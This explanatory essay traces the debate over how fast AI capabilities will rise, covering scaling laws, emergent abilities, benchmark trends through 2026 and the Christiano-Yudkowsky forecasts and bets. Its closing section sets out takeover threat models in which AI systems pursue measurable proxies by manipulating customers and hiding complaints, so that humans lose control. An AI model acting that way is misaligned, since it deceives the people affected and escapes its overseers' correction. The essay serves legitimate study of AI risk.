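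Measuring in years creates a further problem for AI. A commenter calculated that a secret $1 trillion AI project, at a time when the largest cost about $100 million, would be slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power, and concluded that a jump in investment was unlikely to register as a discontinuity. But a ten-thousandfold increase in spending could matter a great deal, even though it would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimated rates of improvement across technologies from patents and found that the fastest-improving fields were mostly in software. A jump of two or three years can transform a field like that, but would hardly be noticeable in bridge-building.

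### Three rates from the same data

The AI Impacts data also give very different probabilities of a jump, depending on the question. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or 0.5% over five years, but 32% of trends had one at some point. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress, so a level of progress picked at random has about a 14% chance of having been reached in a jump.

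The 14% figure is the most relevant to the takeover story, because the story is about how AI passes human level, not what happens in a given year. It supports Shah's point that a jump at one particular place is less likely than a jump somewhere, though the difference is only from 32% to 14%. The figure is probably too high for ordinary technologies, since AI Impacts went looking for jumps.

Even if people agreed on the base rate, most of their disagreement about AI would remain. Suppose two people start at 5%, and one of them thinks the evidence from human evolution is ten times as likely if AI will jump as if it won't. Her odds go from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of 34%. The other thinks the evidence is equally likely either way and stays at 5%. If they had started at 14%, they would end at 62% and 14%. In this example, how they weigh the evidence from human evolution matters more than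 whether they start at 5% or 14%.

Sempere started from about a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump and raised it to perhaps 30% for AI, but he said that he hadn't done so in a principled way and might change his mind with more thought. Christiano preferred to look at AI's own record. He expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew, and said he could legitimately change his mind about this forecast.

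## Scaling laws, GPT-3 and the case for smooth progress

AI's own record became much more informative in January 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) described how a language model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. (A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of one.) Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and they thanked Christiano and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts. Within two years, their curves were among the main evidence that AI would improve smoothly. Language models also provided the best evidence against smooth progress, because particular skills seemed to appear suddenly in larger versions.

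### What the scaling laws measure

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over a test text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 5% chance would have a loss of 3.0, and raising that chance to 8% would lower the loss to 2.5.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. When the models had plenty of data and training time, their loss closely followed

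L(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

where *N* is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which is a cut of 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts it by 5%. Data and computing power had their own exponents, 0.095 and 0.050, and the trend for computing power held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A shallow, wide one did almost as well as a deep, narrow one of the same size.

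The returns are regular but poor. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much computing power. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the curves and knew that they must flatten eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If extended far enough, their equations even contradict each other, at roughly a trillion parameters by their own very uncertain estimate. Later formulas often add a floor. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, the basic law is

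L(*C*) = L∞ + *A* × *C*^−α

where *C* is size, data or computing power, *A* and α are fitted constants, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large *C* gets. Even this is only a local fit, because the slope can differ from one range to another.

One part of the 2020 result soon needed correcting. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers who had ten times the computing power to make their models about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so each should roughly triple. Their model Chinchilla used about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and did better with a quarter of the parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues also left the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of their count, while the Chinchilla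 team included them. These add only about 5% to the count for the largest models from 2020, but in one of the small models, with two layers and a width of 128, there are about 16 times as many of them as of all the parameters Kaplan and colleagues counted.

The curves were still smooth after this correction, but the correction showed that a scaling law describes what current methods achieve with given resources. A better method can shift the whole curve. For two years, developers had been training models that were too large for their data, and the fix was easy to copy. An AI that did AI research might find more such fixes, and a curve fitted beforehand would not account for them.

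### GPT-3 and ability that money can buy

OpenAI extended the curves in May 2020 with GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 kept the design of GPT-2, apart from one change to how the network attends to earlier text, but had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. The loss stayed on the power law for another two orders of magnitude of computing power, with at most a slight departure.

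GPT-3's abilities drew more interest than its loss. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. GPT-2 had shown traces of this ability, but scored 4% on a set of factual questions on which GPT-3 scored 30%. Other researchers had noticed that doubling a model's size brought a gain of only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and had concluded that much more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous LAMBADA record by 18 percentage points.

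For people who expected gradual progress, GPT-3 was evidence against the missing insight, or "secret sauce", that Christiano had doubted. It improved on GPT-2 through a larger model, more data and more compute, with no new idea about intelligence. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the case for scaling at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He had suspected that returns were already shrinking and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, but GPT-3 was well past that size and "the scaling curves still are not bending". He concluded that once developers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger versions, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict so much varied text.

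Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, set out the same reasoning as "the enthusiast's argument": more computing power and data will lower the loss, and because this requires no conceptual advance, except perhaps in hardware, someone will do it. But nostalgebraist had reservations, seeing little evidence on whether the loss would keep falling until only the true randomness of text remained or level off earlier because the remaining patterns were too hard to learn.

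*What if we don't need a hard left turn to reach AGI*, a 2022 forum post, suggested that AGI could come from a long series of ordinary gains. It added up the gains developers might make: two to five orders of magnitude from higher spending, two to four from better hardware, and four to eight from better algorithms, with each algorithmic breakthrough contributing one or two.

The argument for smooth progress is that if ability depends on resources along a known curve, a jump in ability requires a jump in resources. Outsiders can usually foresee a huge budget more easily than a new idea. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest comparable model before it. But the record size had grown about 170-fold in the previous two years, so a tenfold increase was less than a year's growth at that rate. It fell far short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a discontinuity.

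The same evidence also gives some support to the older story, because anyone with enough money who believed in scaling in 2020 could have tried to buy several years of progress at once. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 was expensive by machine learning standards but cheap by those of governments and armies, and thought that rival laboratories lacked conviction more than hardware.

GPT-3 also did not fit Hanson's view well, in which capable AI needs thousands of small tools from a large community of builders. One company had trained one fairly simple program on a lot of text, and it could translate, unscramble words, write news articles and do arithmetic. So GPT-3 was better evidence against the idea of a secret insight than against the idea of one project getting far ahead.

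### Smooth loss, sudden skills

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smoothly falling loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, which is smooth overall but doesn't reveal the specific technologies behind it.

This can happen because loss is an average over all text, and a single skill affects very little of that text. Gwern gave the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that always gets such pronouns right beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. With a rarer skill, the effect is far smaller. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum with 1,000 possible answers. A model that goes from guessing to being certain of the right answer lowers its average loss by ln(1,000)/1,000,000, or about 0.000007, out of a total of around 2,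 which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

Gwern was enthusiastic about scaling but quite pessimistic about predicting its results. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, although his two figures are in different units and the real drop was closer to a quarter. He then estimated that a thousand times more computing power would cut the loss by almost another 30%. He said he did not know what new abilities this would bring and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

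GPT-3's arithmetic became the standard example of a sudden skill. Brown and colleagues had trained eight models of different sizes on the same text and tested each on 2,000 problems of each kind. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 additions in the training text, so memorisation can't explain much of this. The model also often failed to carry a one, which suggests it was working out the sums rather than recalling them.

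Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's overall performance to seasonal averages and its specific skills to the daily weather, which is much harder to forecast. They thought this combination was risky because predictable loss encourages companies to invest in larger models, but the companies don't fully know what they are releasing when the models' skills are unpredictable. They may not find out through testing, because nobody can test for everything. For example, the makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, but players soon found ways to make it discuss any subject.

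The alignment researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued more broadly, in his series "More Is Different for AI", that *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022). He gave four cases in which an increase in quantity had changed the field. Cheap storage made it practical for machines to learn from data. Faster hardware then made deep neural networks better than other methods, and larger language models began to learn from examples in a prompt. His last case was "grokking", which other researchers had reported in 2021. After 1,000 training steps on artificial mathematics problems, small networks got every training example right and almost every new one wrong. Around step 100,000 they suddenly began to solve new problems, and by a million steps they solved nearly all of them.

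Steinhardt dated these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and argued that simple extrapolation implies its own failure, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He admitted that selection and recency had probably biased his list, which is a serious problem for an argument that depends on the spacing of four dates. Some of his cases also took years, and he used "phase transition" only for sharp changes, so someone who expects a continuous takeoff can accept most of what he wrote.

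A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that all his evidence came from the empirical approach he was criticising. Steinhardt replied that he wanted forecasters to rely on data and philosophical argument about equally, whereas he thought most machine learning researchers would give data 95% of the weight.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) contained the largest collection of sudden skills. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and it listed dozens of examples. Some were techniques, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem, which helped only once the model had around 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues thought better data or training could lower these thresholds.

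Both sides can use one of their cases, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance after seeing one example. Brown and colleagues suspected a flaw in its design and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model without that change, and it beat chance. So more resources were enough to beat chance on a task that had seemed to need a new idea. But the people who had built GPT-3, who knew the scaling curves as well as anyone, had not expected that.

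### Real jumps or harsh marking?

In April 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer had noticed that the reported abilities seemed to depend on very specific scoring methods, and the three then examined 29 metrics. If only a perfect answer counts, a small model gets no credit for being nearly right. When they used metrics that gave partial credit, they mostly found smooth improvement.

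*Brain in a Vat* (2023) illustrates the effect with the function *x*ⁿ, which is also the chance of completing *n* steps in a row when each succeeds with probability *x*. The table assumes 50 steps and independent errors that can't be corrected.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

When success on each step rises from 90% to 99%, success on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 60%. Believers in smooth progress can say that nothing jumped, since anyone who had measured success on the steps could have roughly predicted when the system would start finishing tasks. Believers in sudden progress can reply that employers and criminals both need whole tasks completed, and the chance of that has risen more than a hundredfold.

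Both are right about the numbers. People get a warning only if someone is measuring the steps and knows how many the task has. That is easy for addition, but there is no agreed list of steps for breaking into a company's network or doing original research.

Wei and colleagues had already considered in 2022 whether strict marking explained the jumps. On six of their tasks, they found that as models grew, they gave the right answer a steadily higher probability even while their scores were no better than chance. They still thought strict marking was an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only has to choose between options. They also could not use the smoother measure to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

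*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether finer measures would remove sudden jumps in performance on multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese. The researchers followed models through training and replaced the usual right-or-wrong score, first with the probability that the model gave to the correct option and then with a measure of squared error. Improvement still began only after the loss had fallen below a certain level, so a finer measure does not remove every threshold. The result also makes sudden skills somewhat more predictable, because scaling laws forecast loss, but researchers can locate the threshold for a skill only after some model has crossed it.

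Some jumps may have looked sharp because there were so few models to compare. If five models cover many orders of magnitude in size, a steep S-curve can look like a step. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) drew on many more models and found that the abilities Wei and colleagues had listed followed smooth S-curves. The paper often forecast where a curve would rise steeply using only models that did slightly better than chance. These forecasts support continuity more strongly than a change of metric does, because they could have failed. However, they required an existing test and models that already scored above chance on it.

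There may also be fewer separate surprises than it seems. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes researchers who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. If that is right, one improvement in learning from examples could produce sudden gains on dozens of tests.

Other researchers have looked for jumps inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts much of the criticism of scoring but reports abrupt internal changes, though its results do not show how the largest models behave. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail measure but gradually on a finer one. The choice of measure matters to the takeover story because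 a developer who wants a warning needs the finest measure available, while people outside the laboratory will mostly notice when models start to complete whole tasks.

The charts can also mislead about time, because their horizontal axis shows model size or computing power on a logarithmic scale. Three-digit addition went from 8% to 80% only after a 13-fold increase in parameters. If researchers had increased model size slowly, they might have taken years to get that far and seen every stage in between. OpenAI trained the smaller and larger models for the same project and announced them together, so people outside the company saw the whole improvement at once.

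### Broader measures, up to September 2026

Forecasters can now check for jumps on much broader measures than arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023, with GPT-4, to 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5. In an undated analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra then reached 167, according to Epoch AI's page on the model from September 2026. That is 17 points more than GPT-5 in 13 months, which is about the same pace.

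The index shows one change of speed followed by a steady climb, with no leap and none of the continuing acceleration that an intelligence explosion should bring. But it is weak evidence about effects on the world, because ten points at the top of the scale might matter far more than ten points lower down. Yudkowsky asked Christiano in 2021 what to put on the vertical axis, and there is still no agreed answer.

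METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete unit called the "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold growth a year), compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019 (less than fourfold). In March, METR lowered some recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) later put the doubling time at about four months.

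Unremarkable improvements could produce this trend, as the arithmetic of the 50-step task shows. A system that succeeds on 90% of steps has an even chance of finishing six or seven in a row, and one that succeeds on 99% can finish 69 with the same probability. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long, so the horizon may double regularly just because the error rate halves regularly. This is continuous progress in Christiano's sense, since systems that could manage shorter tasks kept arriving before those that could manage longer ones.

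We can't tell from the trend whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. Over two years, a curve that has sped up once looks much like one that will speed up without limit. Larger budgets and better training methods could also explain the faster growth, without any help from AIs doing AI research. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and research projects that take weeks or months are far beyond that limit.

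Among these measures, progress has been least smooth on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. The foundation reported a score of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This rise took less than six months, while the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its usual pace. Ganguli and colleagues had described the same pattern in 2022, with smooth overall performance and abrupt gains on particular tasks.

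A benchmark can exaggerate a jump if its designers choose tasks that current systems fail, because a moderate general improvement may then show up as a steep rise from almost nothing. Three scores are also too few to tell a step from a steep S-curve. On the day of GPT-6 Astra's result, the same model also scored 99.9% on a second setup, in which features designed by OpenAI managed the information the model kept in view. That software added 37 points without any further training, which may be more worrying for people who expect smooth progress. Christiano had allowed in 2021 that abilities could build up unused and then produce a jump when people began to use them.

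None of these measures can rule out an intelligence explosion. Neither can a scaling law, because it relates results to resources and leaves out how fast the resources arrive. Suppose AI systems doing research began to increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) tenfold every month instead of every year. The loss would fall along the same curve twelve times as fast, and a chart of loss against effective compute would look normal. To notice the change, people would need a chart with dates and a good estimate of how much of the research AI was doing.

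## What AlphaGo, Codex and the Maths Olympiad bet were taken to show

Most of these measurements did not exist in the autumn of 2021, when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into forecasts. Christiano pressed for this, offering bets about 2025 and telling Yudkowsky that his and Christiano's disagreement could be tested. He said Yudkowsky's views, as far as they had predicted anything about 2015–2020, had been "much more wrong than right". Yudkowsky thought events in those years had differed from Hanson's view even more than he himself had predicted. Between September and December they argued about half a dozen AI systems, in chat channels and in the comments under the published transcripts.

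### Board games and proteins

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. In his September chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as an example of a small technical change with a large effect, because it added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the break, both here and with AlphaZero, a successor that also taught itself chess. He estimated the jump at a few years of progress and attributed it to DeepMind entering a field of lone programmers.

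Christiano proposed to settle the question with Elo ratings, which measure players by their results against one another. Suppose each doubling of a project's budget adds 100 Elo points, and hobbyists' budgets double every two years. A company that enters with 16 times their budget would gain 400 points at once, which would take the hobbyists eight years. Ratings plotted by date would show a jump, even though each doubling of spending still added the same 100 points.

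Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano drew the spending chart that night. Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that it was smooth, but that left open whether somebody could outspend the field in the same way on the path to AGI. They agreed that Elo becomes unreliable far above human level, where a few programs mostly play each other. Christiano admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail and shouldn't get much credit if he turned out to be right about it. AI Impacts had found no ten-year jump in computer chess, but the jump of a few years that Christiano had conceded would be too small to meet that standard.

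AlphaFold 2, the protein program, gave Christiano and Yudkowsky even less evidence to argue from. Christiano had asked for precedents of a strange prototype going straight from useless to important. Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 was one, or whether it didn't count because it hadn't doubled world output. Christiano said he had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was fairly small. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, but that even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it had worked well.

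They couldn't apply that test because they didn't know how much the field had spent or what better protein predictions were worth. Yudkowsky didn't claim a large practical effect. Two of AlphaFold 2's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so scientists clearly value it, but neither amount can be worked out from a prize.

### GPT-3 and Codex

Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had surprised people who had found Hanson convincing. Christiano replied that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had expected. Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to be unsurprised afterwards. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who had worked on the model at OpenAI, for having clearly predicted it.

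In the comments, Gwern and the forecaster Matthew Barnett disagreed about what made GPT-3 important. Barnett had charted scores on Penn Treebank, an old test of predicting text, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of ordinary progress. Gwern replied that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with that score. He asked who had predicted in 2018 which abilities would appear at which model size, and Barnett knew of nobody who had. Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern, writing that people want to know when humans will land on the moon, "not whether their brain sizes continued on a smooth trend".

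The two men were right about different things, because the test score was roughly predictable but the model's abilities were not. The work on scaling laws found the same. Either side could have claimed GPT-3 as a success only if it had listed, before the training run, what the model would be able to do.

The programming model Codex was only a month old when they first discussed it, so they could still make predictions about it. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. He expected crappy coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, which would speed up programming very significantly "before the end times". He suggested that Codex's annual value would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million and then double every year.

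Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. The two considered betting on whether Codex's income would rise smoothly or in jumps, but both found problems with the idea. Slow adoption could smooth out a jump in ability, competition could keep earnings far below the product's value, and a company's choice of release dates could add jumps to a smooth trend.

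### EfficientZero

On 3 November, Yudkowsky raised what looked like a much cleaner test of Christiano's view. A new program called EfficientZero had reportedly learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. In the conversation published as Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), he wrote that this result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He added that he considered this branch of AI the most relevant to AGI.

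Those numbers suggest a 2,000-fold improvement at face value, but MuZero had also reached a higher standard of play. Rohin Shah noted that the new program scored 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best after equally little practice. Yudkowsky sensibly objected that the gain should be measured by how many frames the older method would need to catch up, not by scores. Gwern estimated that it would need about four times as many. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so he did not consider another fourfold gain "mindblowing".

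Christiano also said what would have counted against his view. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort to learn Atari games from two hours of play and failed, he would have given a new team only a 10–20% chance of a big improvement. He said a big commercial application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. He thought learning Atari games in two hours was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

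In response to this answer, Yudkowsky returned to his argument about secrets. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI not coming from such a neglected area of the field, and Christiano agreed that it did.

Holden Karnofsky asked why the conversation hadn't stopped once the estimate fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, since fourfold in two years was the standard speed of software improvement. DeepMind then published similar work. A friend there told Beth Barnes, another participant, that the company had tried the main idea before it was focused on learning from little data, and had then ignored it for a while. Christiano claimed credit for all of this, and Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point".

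Yudkowsky qualified the concession by warning that most weeks are uneventful even if progress is jerky, so Christiano would collect small wins most of the time and Yudkowsky would win them back every year or two. He was right, so a few months of forecasts could not have settled much.

### Why bets were hard to find

Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that eventually ends the world smoothly. Both stories imply that forecasters should extrapolate current trends for the next few years, but only Christiano had a theory of what would happen along the way.

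Yudkowsky named three things he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years, and $10 trillion being spent on training one model. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the third only after the dangers of AI had reached a crisis. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on that before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end.

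Christiano thought forecasters should still lose credibility for being vague. Someone who gives many surprising events a 12% chance should lose credibility relative to someone who gives them 4% each time an event fails to occur. If they make eight independent bets and none of the events occurs, the odds shift towards the more sceptical forecaster by a factor of (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one occurs, the odds shift towards the other forecaster by a factor of about 1.6. Christiano and Yudkowsky found only one clear disagreement to bet on, and even eight would move a neutral observer only modestly.

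### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six problems over two days. A gold medal usually takes about five solutions, sometimes four. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, at first thought an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away and gave it about a 1% chance by 2024. Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" if there were shocking headlines in 2023 and then an AI gold medal in 2024.

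A commenter mentioned that Metaculus forecasters put the chance by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled this to at least 16%, but said he would need to look into it before going higher. Christiano's estimate was below 4%. Ajeya Cotra suggested that Christiano specify gold, since he found a bronze much less impressive. Christiano then looked through recent contests, found that he had underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold, and doubled his estimate to 8%.

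Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest would reach gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the contestants' time limits. An existing public challenge also required the developer to release the system openly, but neither man cared about that. They staked credibility rather than money. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and specified how to identify that problem. Yudkowsky never gave a competing number.

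In July 2024, DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard, one point short of gold, although some solutions took days. They solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. But they failed to solve problem 3, which was the hardest that year under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold level. According to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result that the contest's own markers had graded. Both systems solved five problems, scored 35 points out of 42 and failed on problem 6, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. Christiano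 had given an AI an 8% chance of reaching gold, which happened, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which did not.

The deadline had caused some confusion, because both men had at times said "the end of 2025" instead of "before the 2025 contest". The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged success, so nobody had to judge which deadline applied. According to a reader's comment under Christiano's post, it resolved to yes after he confirmed the result.

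### What a factor of two can show

Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so he won what Christiano called one bit of credit. An observer who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67% to 33%. Without a gold medal, the observer would have moved only to 52% to 48% in Christiano's favour. These figures assume that both probabilities were careful statements of each man's theory, but Christiano said that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

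The two men's numbers also help in judging which forecaster to trust on this question, but not how fast takeoff will be. Judging that requires knowing how much likelier a gold medal was in a world heading for a hard takeoff than in one heading for a slow takeoff. Nobody estimated this, and the two forecasts are a poor substitute. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of a gold medal above 16%, and they didn't need a theory of takeoff to do so. Even if a gold medal were twice as likely in the hard-takeoff world, someone who began at 30% for a hard takeoff would need five or six independent results like this one to reach 95%.

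Christiano had listed the bet's limits. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and mattered little economically, so the result couldn't test his claim about crowded, profitable fields. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. He still expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual scaling. It would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

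The second change is easier to defend than the first. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei's claim that the method was not narrow or specific to the task. If so, the medal came from general progress in language models rather than a special push on theorem proving. Wei also described it as the latest step in a series of benchmarks whose problems take top humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and then 100 minutes. This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes fast, continuous progress. The medal came sooner than Christiano expected, but the way it was achieved fits his theory quite well.

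### The other predictions in 2026

The September chat contained several other statements that people can now check. The table shows how far each one separated the two men.

| Prediction in 2021 | Made by | Did the other view allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants improve step by step and greatly speed up programming | Christiano | Yes |
| AI investment reaches trillions of dollars a year, with revenue probably in the trillions too | Christiano | Barely; Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" |
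| Google spends hundreds of billions on automating AI research before the end | Christiano | Perhaps, but with little effect on world output |
| World output stays near its trend until the world ends | Yudkowsky | Yes for the early years, no for the last ones |
| Codex's abilities jump at various points, and imitators appear | Yudkowsky | Mostly, if the jumps are small |

Christiano's forecast about investment has held up best of those on which he and Yudkowsky disagreed. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from $410 billion. Much of this pays for data centres that serve customers rather than for research, and AI revenue is still far below trillions of dollars. But spending on this scale fits Christiano's picture far better than Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation would keep AI from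 earning enough to attract it. The narrower forecast about Google has not come true yet. SiliconANGLE reported in July that its parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $195–205 billion in total in 2026.

Coding assistants did improve through a long series of releases. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that coding assistants increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. That gap supports Yudkowsky's warning about bottlenecks, though the ones he described were mainly regulatory.

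Christiano's curve for the value of Codex was much too low if read as a forecast for coding AI in general. Starting below $10 million and doubling every year, it would be under $320 million in 2026. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that one product, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion six months after its general release. Yudkowsky had said that if he were to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, such as Codex or romantic chatbots. That was a good guess, but other companies were already selling coding assistants, so income across the market rose less abruptly than income from Claude Code.

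World output has stayed near its trend so far, which is consistent with both views, so the automation of AI research is more informative. Christiano expected it to happen gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen", though he wanted to know what the phrase meant before being definite. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If these ratings, which the company made using its own models, are roughly right, AI research has entered the partly automated stage that Christiano predicted, but the share rose that much in six months.

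## Arguments for AI risk rebuilt without an explosion

Between March 2019 and April 2021, Christiano, Richard Ngo and Joseph Carlsmith each published an argument that people could permanently lose control of the future to AI whether progress was fast or slow. Christiano wrote a short essay, Ngo a report, and Carlsmith a much longer report that puts a probability on each step of his argument.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

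*What failure looks like* describes two ways humans could lose control to AI. Christiano thought both were more realistic than a surprise takeover by one malicious system. Clarke and colleagues later used both in their 2020 survey.

The first starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make his society better is much harder, because no quick test shows which advice was right. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it will help people much more with easily measured goals. Companies will use it to raise profits, and police forces will use it to lower reported crime. Christiano thought they would eventually do this mostly by manipulating customers and hiding complaints.

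People could correct this for a while by choosing better measures. But once the world became too complex for anyone to follow, they would have to leave that choice to AI as well, and train it on something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a time, and any country that held back would fall behind. Human values would end up as one fairly weak influence among many.

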